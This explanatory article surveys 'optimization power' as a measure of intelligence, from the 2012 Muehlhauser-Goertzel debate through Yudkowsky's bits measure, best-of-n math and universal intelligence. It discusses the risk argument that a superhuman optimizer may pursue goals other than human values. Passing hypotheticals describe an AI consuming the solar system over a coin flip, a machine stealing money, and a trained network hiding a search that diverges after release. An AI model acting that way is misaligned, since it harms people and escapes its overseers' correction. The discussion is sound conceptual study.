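# Optimization power as a measure of intelligence, and the argument that superhuman AI will optimize for something other than human values

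## Optimization power and the argument built on it

Optimization power measures how far a mind, or a mindless process such as natural selection, moves the world up some ranking of outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it. Some people who think about the future of artificial intelligence prefer the term to "intelligence" and use it to argue that a machine with vastly more optimization power than humans have would almost certainly steer the world toward something humans do not want. Luke Muehlhauser put that argument to Ben Goertzel in April 2012, and Goertzel rejected it the next day.

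Muehlhauser was Executive Director of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is a machine that can handle the whole range of problems people handle, not only chess or translation. Goertzel was trying to build one. He chaired Novamente, an AGI company, had founded the AGI conference series, and estimated that his team had implemented perhaps half the design of OpenCog, his main project.

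In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel gave his working definition of intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. Under that definition the goal can be anything, even turning every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse. Yet Goertzel also felt that this was a stupid goal, and that a real superintelligence would be very unlikely to end up with it. Muehlhauser could not see what "stupid" meant here, since it was not the opposite of "intelligent" under either Goertzel's definition or his own, which was "efficient cross-domain optimization". He offered to stop using the word "intelligence" and talk directly about what the word referred to.

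On 19 April, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that "perhaps the word 'intelligence' is getting in our way" and proposed "optimization power" instead. By this he meant, roughly, an agent's ability to shape the world to its own preferences "across a very broad range of possible preference orderings and environments". He assumed that he and Goertzel both expected machines with far more of this ability than humans within a century or two. Such a machine, he argued, "will almost certainly be optimizing the world for something other than what humans want", because human values are intricate and easily spoiled, and people are still confused about what their own values are. He gave the example of a machine whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. It would simply be very good at solving it, by whatever means that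 took.

Goertzel answered on 20 April that this was like a dog regarding a human as an "eating and mating power", a description that is partly right but misses most of what humans do. He was not confident that the activity of a superhuman mind "will be usefully describable as optimizing anything".

They stopped soon afterwards without agreeing. At the end, Goertzel complained that people at the Singularity Institute held strong intuitions but gave arguments for much weaker conclusions. He said the same of himself, since he was convinced that a properly raised OpenCog would be benevolent but could argue only that it might be. The remark is fair to both men, as Muehlhauser's "almost certainly" and Goertzel's doubt each get a sentence or two in the exchange, without a full defense.

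### Why Muehlhauser wanted a different word

Muehlhauser had explained his reasons at more length in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a book chapter with his colleague Louie Helm (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012). They note that researchers have many competing definitions of intelligence, and they also worry that the word makes whatever it describes sound good. When psychologists asked laypeople what they associate with intelligence, people named cleverness and verbal skill, but also carefulness, self-confidence and social competence. They also said that intelligent people are less likely to be dishonest or unreliable. The associations vary between cultures (Chinese respondents stressed modesty and perseverance, among other things), but they are overwhelmingly positive. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute this partly to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing's other qualities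 by whether one likes it.

They say that experts do this too. They cite the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people and gave as partial evidence that criminality among humans falls as IQ rises. They reply that this correlation comes from human brains in human societies, so there is no reason to expect it in a machine that has neither. They therefore write "machine superoptimizer" where others write "superintelligence". The term means a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals in a wide variety of environments, and implies nothing else about it. A superoptimizer whose goal is to make paperclips need not be honest or conscious, and need not ever decide that it has made enough.

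Replacing "intelligence" with "optimization power" blocks the common but bad inference from "very smart" to "probably wise and kind". It does not show that the machine's goals will be bad, because the definition doesn't specify what the goals are. To get as far as "almost certainly", Muehlhauser needs the claim about what human values are like and some account of how machines acquire their goals. Calling something an optimizer also means assuming that it moves the world toward outcomes that rank higher on some scale, which Goertzel refused to grant.

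### The terms, on the way to the airport

The idea is a few years older than the exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, developed it in a series of blog posts in 2008. One of them, *Belief in Intelligence*, gives the clearest example. A friend is driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict which way he will turn at each intersection, but you know before you get into the car that the drive will end at the airport.

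An astronomer usually predicts where a planet will be next year by running a model forward, step by step, from where it is now. In the car, you can predict the last step without being able to predict any of the earlier ones, or even knowing which part of the city you started from. According to Yudkowsky, you do need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, that he is a good enough planner to get you there, and that he knows the city well enough to drive in it.

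What he wants is separate from his planning and his knowledge. Suppose he has secretly decided to take you to a surprise party instead. His planning and his knowledge of the streets are unchanged, and they now make it equally predictable that you will arrive at the party. Muehlhauser's whole argument depends on this separation, and the terms that follow mostly serve to keep the parts distinct.

An *outcome* is one of the ways the drive could end: at the terminal with an hour to spare, with ten minutes to spare, or after the plane has left. A *preference ordering* ranks the outcomes from worst to best. It puts an hour above ten minutes and ten minutes above a missed flight, but doesn't indicate how much better one is than the next.

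A ranking of outcomes is often not enough to choose an action. Suppose the highway gives a 90% chance of arriving with an hour to spare and a 10% chance of a traffic jam and a missed flight, while the back roads are certain to get you there with ten minutes to spare. To choose between them, the friend needs a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number that also reflects how much better it is than the others. If an hour to spare counts for 100, ten minutes for 95 and a missed flight for 0, the highway is worth 90 on average and the back roads 95, so he should take the back roads. If you hate rushing, and ten minutes to spare counts for only 60, he should take the highway, even though the ranking is the same. Yudkowsky likewise says in his post *Optimization* (13 September 2008) that a ranking is enough to judge the result a process achieved, but that judging its choices among uncertain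 prospects requires knowing or inferring a utility function.

Measuring skill also requires a *baseline distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimizer were absent or acted at random. A driver who flipped a coin at every intersection would hardly ever reach the airport's departures hall, so arriving there is a sign that somebody was steering. If you were already on a nonstop airport shuttle, your friend's advice to stay in your seat wouldn't make you more likely to arrive, however good that outcome was. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (27 October 2008) expresses this comparison as a number of bits, which increases as an equally good result becomes rarer under the baseline.

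Yudkowsky describes his baseline both as what would happen if the optimizer were absent and as what would happen if it acted at random, but these are different baselines. Without your friend, you would probably have called a taxi and caught the plane anyway, so he did very little for you by the first baseline, though he did a great deal compared with the coin-flipper. Anyone who quotes a figure for optimization power has chosen a baseline, whether or not they mention it.

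The last two terms are *final goal*, something wanted for its own sake, and *instrumental goal*, something wanted because it helps achieve another goal. Getting you to your flight is your friend's final goal, at least during this drive. A full tank and a clear road are instrumental goals, because he wants them only to get you there. The same instrumental goal can serve many final goals. A full tank would be just as useful for driving to the harbor, so a stranger who saw your friend at the gas station could guess that he was going somewhere, but not where. Yudkowsky makes the same point about alien machinery. Someone who found highly conductive power cables drifting in space could infer that an optimizer had produced them, but not what the electricity was for.

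### When a destination is not a goal

One reader of the airport post objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers either, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that makes gravity a genius. The objection is a good one because it shows that reaching a predictable ending by an unpredictable path is not enough to demonstrate intelligence.

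Other readers supplied most of the answer. If you block the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas your friend still gets to the airport when the city closes a bridge. He finds another route, even driving away from the airport for a while if that is quicker. You can predict where the ball will stop just from how it moves at each point, but to predict where your friend will end up, you have to know where he is trying to go.

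Yudkowsky proposes much the same test in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He finds it useful to talk about optimization when outside disturbances make the intermediate steps unpredictable but leave a narrow final outcome predictable. He sees no need to say that a coin that always lands heads "wants" to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is enough. He also concedes that the test depends partly on who is predicting. A powerful enough mind might not need the idea that humans have goals, because it could model the physical workings of a human brain. If so, "optimizer" is partly a word for things that we find easier to predict by their goals than by their workings, and it is not obvious in advance whether the word will suit a mind much larger than ours.

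### From one drive to a general ability

Muehlhauser's definition is meant to measure ability across a very broad range of preference orderings and environments, and the drive involves only one of each. Because any agent has only the preferences it has, measuring this means considering how well it would do if it had others. We would need to know whether your friend could get you to the stadium, or across a city he had never seen, and whether he could do equally well at tasks that have nothing to do with driving.

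In 2008 Yudkowsky used "optimization power" for the improbability of a result under a single ordering, and kept "intelligence" for optimization that uses few resources and works across many domains. Muehlhauser's "optimization power" includes the breadth across domains but not the efficient use of resources. The phrase has therefore been used for both a property of a single result and a general ability, and a way of measuring the first does not automatically give a way of measuring the second.

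### Where people part ways

Three questions divide people over the argument, and it is possible to take almost any combination of positions on them.

Yudkowsky wrote that exact measurement of optimization power is out of reach for the vast majority of real problems, and he offered the idea as an ideal for cruder methods to approximate. In a May 2012 forum thread, *How to measure optimisation power*, a participant asked whether an agreed measure existed and was told that Yudkowsky's was of little practical use. The argument about superhuman AI can work with rough measurements, but it is harder to see how it works with none, since "vastly greater than human" has to mean something that a person could in principle check.

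Muehlhauser thought that if a system has a great deal of optimization power, and human values are complex and fragile, it very nearly follows that the system will have a wrong goal. Goertzel thought that a system's intelligence and the goals it ends up with are closely tied in practice, whatever may be possible in principle.

The remaining question is whether advanced minds can usefully be described as optimizers at all, which Goertzel doubts. If he is right, the other two questions don't apply, because there would be no ranking of outcomes by which to measure progress and no final goal that could be wrong. That would not show that such minds are safe, since a mind that can't usefully be described as optimizing anything might still change the world in ways people very much do not want.

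## Measuring optimization for a single goal

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure takes one result and one preference ordering and produces a number. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best. Add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one that happened, including that outcome itself. The score is the negative base-two logarithm of the total:

bits of optimization = −log₂ (baseline probability of doing at least this well)

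Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline, and the optimizer gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

An action can usually lead to several outcomes. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) score an action by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action. An action with a 50% chance of producing the best of the eight outcomes and a 50% chance of producing the second best would score 2.5 bits.

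The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of randomly shuffling the letters of a book until they form a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion tries. A probability of one in a trillion is only about 40 bits, and each further bit halves the probability.

Yudkowsky also treats the score as evidence of an optimizer. It reflects how surprised you would be by the outcome if you believed no optimizer was around, so a high score should make you suspect one. A reader correctly objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. The evidence depends on how likely the actual outcome is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one. If you knew that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that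 well only one time in 1,024. The score measures how good a result is compared with chance, but you need more information to work out what caused it.

### The best of 1,024 random tries

The score of a blind search, which draws n outcomes at random from the baseline and keeps the best one, gives a sense of how much optimization a bit represents.

For each draw, take the fraction of the baseline that is at least as good. If there are so many possible outcomes that ties never happen, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The machine keeps the draw with the smallest fraction, and its score is the logarithm of one over that fraction. In natural logarithms, the value for a single draw follows the same distribution as the lifetime of a light bulb that fails at random after one year on average. The machine's score is then the lifetime of the last of n bulbs. With n bulbs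 burning, the first failure takes 1/n of a year on average, the next takes another 1/(n−1), and the last bulb on its own takes a full year. The total is the n-th harmonic number:

H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

Dividing the harmonic number by ln 2 gives the expected score in bits. For n = 1,024 tries, the harmonic number is about 7.51, so the expected score is about 10.8 bits. Each doubling of the number of tries adds roughly one bit, so a blind searcher needs about a million tries to reach an expected score of 20.8 bits.

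People who work on language models use the same procedure and call it "best-of-n". The model writes n answers, a reward function scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. They usually describe the effect by its KL divergence from the baseline, which is the average of the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its baseline probability, with outcomes weighted by how often the new process produces them.

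Under best-of-n, an outcome that beats a fraction u of the baseline becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio for the winning draw. The logarithm is ln n + (n−1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit and equals about 1.44 bits. For 1,024 tries, the divergence is 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits.

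That is 2.3 bits less than Yudkowsky's score for the same search, because his score measures how high the outcome ranks, while the KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed. With only one try there is no selection, so the KL divergence is zero, but the expected score is still 1.44 bits because even a random outcome is usually better than some of the others. Because the KL divergence doesn't depend on the preference ordering, a machine that keeps the *worst* of 1,024 tries also has a KL divergence of 8.6 bits, though its expected score is close to zero.

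The KL formula is only an upper bound when the outcomes are discrete, which many papers overlooked. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their example has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. However many tries you allow, selection can at most make the good outcome certain, which is 1 bit, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the same outcome is unlikely to turn up twice among the n tries. If no single outcome has a baseline probability above one in a billion, their bound puts the error for 1,024 tries at about 0.002 nats or less.

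More bits also don't produce proportionally better results. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, by Mroueh and Nitsure, shows that the average gain in reward can grow at most with the square root of the KL divergence if extremely high rewards are rare enough under the baseline (no more common than in the tail of a bell curve). Going from a thousand tries to a million roughly doubles the KL divergence but raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 50%.

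### Choosing a baseline

All these figures assume a known baseline. Everybody agrees on the baseline for a program that draws random samples, but the drive to the airport could be measured against either the coin-flipper or the taxi. Suppose the route has twenty junctions with two ways out of each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the terminal. Your friend then scores 20 bits against the coin-flipper, but only 0.07 bits against a taxi with a 95% chance of getting you there in time for your plane.

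Daniel Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* extends this point. Filan imagines playing Go and trying hard to win, without knowing that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts playing badly. His side would therefore be more likely to win without him. Judged against what would happen in his absence, he isn't optimizing for anything and may even seem to be trying to lose, although he is trying to win.

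You can't avoid the choice by using your own honest beliefs as the baseline. *Meaning and Agency* (Abram Demski, 2023) explains why, using the airport case. You don't know which way your friend will turn at any junction, but you expect him to get you to the airport, so the arrival is no surprise and scores almost nothing. A useful baseline must leave out what you know about your friend's skill but keep the rest of your picture of the city. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector", because you have to know where the agent is before you can remove it. He therefore thinks the measure can be used to check agents you have already found, but not to find them.

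Alex Altair, who was working on his own formal account of optimization, replied that people handle this well enough in practice. Sometimes they discover an optimizer they didn't know about, as when they climb a hill expecting forest and find a grid of suburban houses. Their honest beliefs are then a good baseline. At other times they want to judge someone they already know about, such as a competent friend, and they imagine what a typical person would have done in the friend's place. Demski agreed that people can do this, but he doubted that there was a satisfying mathematical version that didn't rely on an agent detector.

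Demski's problem is less serious than it sounds for the argument about superhuman AI, because people usually know which machine they are asking about. It is much more serious for anyone trying to find an optimizer hidden inside a trained network.

Demski proposes replacing the comparison with what he calls endorsement. Roughly, Alice sees Bob as optimizing for a goal if she would copy his choice, once she learned of it, were she pursuing that goal herself. This test uses Alice's actual beliefs about the world, without removing anyone from it. The drawback is that endorsement has no degrees, unlike Yudkowsky's measure. Demski hoped to recover them by asking which of two people's choices Alice would follow if she knew both.

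One reader found that this doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose Alice wants to guess a hidden coin flip. Yasmin peeks and reports it wrongly 25% of the time, Zoe peeks and reports it wrongly 1% of the time, and Xavier reports only whether Zoe got it wrong. (The names are added here.) Alice would follow Yasmin over Xavier and Zoe over Yasmin. But if she hears from Zoe and Xavier together, she will guess the opposite of what Zoe reports whenever Xavier says Zoe is wrong. Demski accepted the example and wondered whether a different definition would avoid the problem.

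### Effort, stakes and a single coin

Even with an agreed baseline, the score doesn't depend on how hard the result was to find. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that each require outputting ten million bits. In the first, neighboring bits must match. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits against a baseline of random strings. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings do that, so success scores fewer bits, even though the second task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

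Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people see the solution immediately and don't notice that their minds have done any work. Someone who could only submit random strings to a sealed tester and learn whether each one passed would find it harder to hit a string of identical bits than a song. Difficulty depends on who is searching, so he leaves it out of the measure. He thinks what people call "impressive" is a more complicated idea that combines optimization power with facts about how human minds search.

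This is a reasonable defense of the definition, but it also means that a high score doesn't show that anything clever happened. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first gets a vastly higher score. Yudkowsky's own idea of intelligence therefore also accounts for the resources used.

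The score can also be tiny when the consequences are enormous. Another commenter on the 2008 post described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI might vaporize the coin, then surround the sun with machinery to power an endless search of the universe, in case it had been tricked and the coin still existed. But chance achieves the goal about half the time, so the AI can never score more than about 1 bit. In Yudkowsky's own example, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the switch is equally likely to be in either position, setting it correctly also scores 1 bit.

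*Measuring Optimization Power* offers a partial answer. Yudkowsky suggests that if you know the utility function, you can score the *plan* instead of the outcome, by asking how few of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. The plan with the machinery around the sun would score very highly, because very few random plans make it so unlikely that the coin lands heads. But this method requires a baseline over plans as well as numbers for the outcomes.

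The coin example matters for Muehlhauser's argument because he is worried about how much of the world a machine will change in pursuit of its goal. Yudkowsky's bits measure how highly the machine itself ranks the outcome it achieves, so a machine with a modest-sounding goal could use up a solar system and still score very few bits.

### When the ranking is not enough

The measure depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so a small improvement and a huge one score the same if they move past the same share of the baseline outcomes. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, getting the middle one for certain scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. A gamble with an even chance of the worst and the best scores 0.79 bits on average, because the worst scores 0 and the best scores log₂ 3, or 1.58. The gamble scores higher than the certain 3, although its expected utility is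 only 2.

Doing nothing can even score higher on average than an action that raises expected utility. If you leave the three outcomes to chance, the average score is 0.72 bits and the expected utility is 2.33. Securing the middle outcome raises the expected utility to 3 but lowers the score to 0.58 bits.

Altair doesn't think this counts against the measure. In his view, a system optimizes when its state moves up an ordering, which doesn't require numbers. Agents need numbers because they have to choose between gambles, like the friend deciding between the highway and the back roads. Natural selection doesn't involve such choices. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page on the formal theory, likewise starts from an order over a system's states. An ordering works for describing where a system ends up. But a superhuman AI would have to choose between gambles all the time, and it is odd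 if a better choice by such a machine can get a lower score.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that uses the utilities, but a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every utility, or doubling them all, doesn't change the agent's choices. They first tried measuring every utility relative to the worst outcome. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome then scores 0.81 bits. But adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits.

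The researcher John Wentworth converts utilities into probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. In an efficient code based on these probabilities, better outcomes get shorter descriptions, and maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average description length in bits. The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't provide a new measure, because the number of bits by which one action beats another is just the difference in their expected utilities. The certain utility of 3 beats the gamble by 1 bit. Doubling all the utilities raises that margin to 2 bits, even though it doesn't change what the agent wants.

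In a sequel that August they wrote down what a good measure should satisfy. Their setup has a default distribution over outcomes, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function. They set six formal conditions:

- The score changes smoothly, without jumps, when the probabilities or utilities change.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
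- The score is zero when the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- The score of a mixture of two actions is the same mixture of their scores. If you toss a coin to decide between an action worth 2 bits and one worth 4, the result is worth 3.

Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the second, third and sixth and fails the rest. The three-outcome example above showed that it fails the fourth and fifth. It also fails the first, because if the worst outcome's utility rises gradually from 0 to 3, getting the middle outcome for certain scores 0.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, and then the score drops to 0.

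Each condition seems weak, but together they determine the measure except for its unit. The sixth means that an action's score is an average of scores for individual outcomes. The fifth requires these averages to rank actions in the same order as expected utility does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the standard foundation for utility functions, implies that the outcome scores can then differ from utilities only in their zero and their unit. The fourth condition fixes the zero, so an action's score must be its gain in expected utility over the default, measured in some unit. One possible unit is the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, which gives the certain 3 a score of 0.17 and the gamble −0.08.

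This isn't quite an impossibility proof, because the unit may depend on the default distribution and the utilities. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept that a clever choice of unit might still lead somewhere interesting, but they consider the result moderately strong evidence against that. A reader questioned the fifth condition by imagining somebody who wants to maximize his income and can either take a menial job or rob people at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so it must score higher under this condition, and the reader asked why it should if the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to credit only optimization that is useful to the optimizer, which is different from difficulty.

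Scott Garrabrant, who had worked with Demski on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the sixth condition. His measure starts with disturbance, which is how far an action moves the world from its default, regardless of what anyone wants. KL divergence can measure this, averaged this time over what would have happened by default. The amount of optimization is the *least* disturbance needed to reach an expected utility at least as high as the action's. An action that changes the world drastically, for a gain that a small change would have produced, scores only as much as the small change. An action that makes things worse gets a negative score, whose size is the least disturbance needed to get back to the default level.

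For the three outcomes, the cheapest way to raise expected utility to 3 is to shift the probabilities from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. That gives the following scores:

| Action | Expected utility | Yudkowsky (bits) | Garrabrant (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to chance | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Even gamble on worst and best | 2 | 0.79 | −0.02 |

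Garrabrant's numbers put the actions in the right order. His measure also removes the 1-bit limit on the AI with the coin, so the AI's score keeps rising as it makes heads less likely. It scores about 9 bits when the chance of heads is one in a million and about 19 when it is one in a trillion. But making the best possible outcome completely certain scores infinitely many bits, even if that outcome had a 99.9% chance of happening anyway. The measure can also no longer score a single outcome, only a whole probability distribution. It still uses a default distribution, so Demski's question about where that distribution comes from still needs an answer.

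### Systems that return to their target

Alex Flint avoids much of this by treating the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as one system. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. He calls the set of starting states the basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

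One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1, measures the error by squaring the guess, subtracting 2 and squaring the result, and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce the error. If you overwrite the guess with another number while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if you changed one of its central variables like this. A building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint behaves like the square root program. If you remove a wall at night, they put it back the next day. Billiard balls don't correct for changes in this way, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. Neither does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit you push it into.

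The test applies to the whole system, so no one has to imagine the system without its agent. Demski agrees that this removes the need for his unnatural baseline. The test also covers systems with no separate agent. For example, a tree grows toward its full size and regrows if cut back, but it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree is doing the optimizing.

Flint's definition counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. If you move the ball, it will still roll down, unless a fence blocks it. If the system also includes a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom, the robot will lift it over the fence. Flint compares systems by the variety and size of the disturbances they can withstand, and by how small a change would give them a different target. Flipping a few bits in the robot's memory could make it push the ball uphill, but no microscopic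 change to the valley would send the ball uphill.

This robustness is close to what people fear in a superhuman AI, that it will reach its target whatever anybody puts in its way. But Flint doesn't reduce it to a single number, which makes it harder to compare how much two systems optimize. Calling one set of states "much smaller" than another also requires a way to measure them. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by researchers in the field, counts simple systems with attractors as optimizers and suggests using the idea of an agent to pick out the interesting ones. According to the page, there is still no accepted formal definition of optimization.

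Flint tested his definition on two cases from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). Filan argues against the loose definition that a system optimizes for something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were missing or did something random. A cap keeps water in a bottle far better than no cap, but it seems wrong to say that the cap is optimizing for anything. Filan admits that Yudkowsky's full definition doesn't count the cap as an optimizer, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the cap than any goal would be. He therefore adds a second example, his liver, which is too complicated to describe that easily. He couldn't earn money without his liver, but it isn't optimizing for his bank balance.

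Flint's answer about the bottle cap is convincing. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so there are no fewer target states than starting states, and a molecule taken out has no tendency to go back in. He says it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is an optimizer, just as it is a mistake to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The person and the economy together form a system that tends toward a higher bank balance, and the liver is a necessary part of that system.

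Filan worried that training an AI to earn a high reward could produce, without anyone realizing it, a network that itself searches for actions that score well on some other measure. The two measures might agree closely during training and diverge after release. He wanted a definition that would let people find such a search by examining the network's workings before running it. Flint's test doesn't provide this, because it depends on how a system behaves when something disturbs it. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

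## Measuring it across many goals and environments

A machine can score very highly on one goal without being intelligent in any ordinary sense. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That result represents a great many bits of optimization power compared with random legal moves, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Yudkowsky compares it to a bee, which builds hives but not dams, and to a beaver, which builds dams but not hives. A person who watches both might think of building a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger.

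A narrow optimizer is also easy to beat from outside its domain. Yudkowsky points out that if the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked Deep Blue off the table. That takes very little optimization compared with finding good moves among hundreds of millions per second, and Deep Blue couldn't have resisted because it had no model of anything outside chess. You can't predict who will win a real conflict by comparing how many bits each side scores in its best domain.

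Natural selection has the breadth that Deep Blue lacked, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it needed millions of real trials on living things, whereas an engineer can reject most bad designs by thinking about them. Yudkowsky wanted a definition under which natural selection is less intelligent than a person, so in October 2008 he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He suggested measuring optimization power as before and dividing it by the resources used, such as time, memory and computing power.

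### The trouble with dividing

Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for the same blog, told him that dividing wouldn't work. The blind search described earlier, which draws outcomes at random and keeps the best, shows why. With 1,024 tries, its expected score is 10.8 bits, or about 0.01 bits per try. With a million tries, it is 20.8 bits, or about 0.00002 bits per try. The same program looks 500 times less intelligent when it is given more time. It looks most intelligent with only one try, because it then gets 1.44 bits on average for picking a single outcome at random.

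Yudkowsky gave up most of the formula a day later in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Suppose one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to steps, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. It gained the extra 40 bits with twice the computing, while a blind searcher would need about a trillion times as many tries. He admitted that dividing by "total resources" was handwaving, meant to make people pay attention to resources.

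Hanson preferred a production function, which describes how much a system produces from each combination of inputs. You could then measure how much output rises when you add a little more of one input, including whatever feature of the system you take to be its intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that this works best when inputs and outputs come in interchangeable units. Two copies of an essay are worth about as much as one, and nobody can say how many units of memory went into writing it. Market prices would put everything on one scale, but the measure would then depend on how clever the people setting the prices are, and you couldn't use it to measure the intelligence of the whole economy.

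He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks one mind above another if the first does better with the same resources, but leaves many pairs unranked. This is much less informative than a numerical score, but it is enough to rank human engineers above natural selection. He wrote that engineers would produce far better designs if they had 3.85 billion years and could run as many experiments as natural selection has.

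### Wealth, power and a bank password

Hanson had already raised a more basic problem in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. He asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve things that would otherwise be very unlikely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) raises the same problem in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, observing that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

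One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested separating intelligence from power by comparing programs. If two programs have the same computer, robots and money, the one that gets more done is more intelligent. If the same program runs twice with different amounts of money, the copy with more money is more powerful but no more intelligent. This works as long as you can decide what counts as a resource.

Another reader makes that harder with an example in which somebody tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now change the world far more than Einstein can, though he has no more status or strength. He can think of an action that doesn't occur to Einstein, which is logging in, but nobody would call him more intelligent for it.

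The password is a piece of knowledge, and knowledge is a large part of what makes people capable, so it is hard to discount as a mere resource. Testing the fool on a wide range of goals doesn't help much either, because money is useful for almost any goal. It would help him cure a disease, build a cathedral or win an election. Changing the environment reveals how he differs from Einstein. In a world without that bank, the password is useless, but Einstein can still reason.

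The same answer applies to Stalin, whose power depended on his position in one state. A commenter on the forum post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* argues that doing well in a wide range of environments is closer to intelligence, because reasoning is the only thing you bring to all of them, whereas achieving many goals in a fixed environment is a matter of power and resources.

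For Muehlhauser's argument, though, we shouldn't factor out wealth and passwords completely. A machine that has stolen a billion dollars is more dangerous than an identical machine that hasn't, and a brilliant program on an isolated computer can't steer the world. Yudkowsky said that if you care about raw impact, you should talk about optimization power directly. A measure of intelligence is more useful for predicting what a machine could eventually do, since a clever machine with few resources may find ways to get more.

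### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to measure intelligence across many goals and environments with a formula comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and summarized what the definitions had in common as "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) suggest calling this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence.

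To make it precise, Legg and Hutter imagine an agent exchanging signals with an environment, one step at a time. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened so far.
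- μ is one environment. It can be any that a computer program could simulate, including games of chance, so long as the total reward it pays out never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts 1,024 times less.
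- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the weighted total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Giving infinitely many environments the same positive weight would make the total infinite. If the weight instead halves with each extra bit in an environment's program, the total stays between 0 and 1, provided that no valid program is the beginning of another. This also gives simpler environments more weight, so an environment where the second button always gives a reward counts more than one where the rewarded button follows a long arbitrary list.

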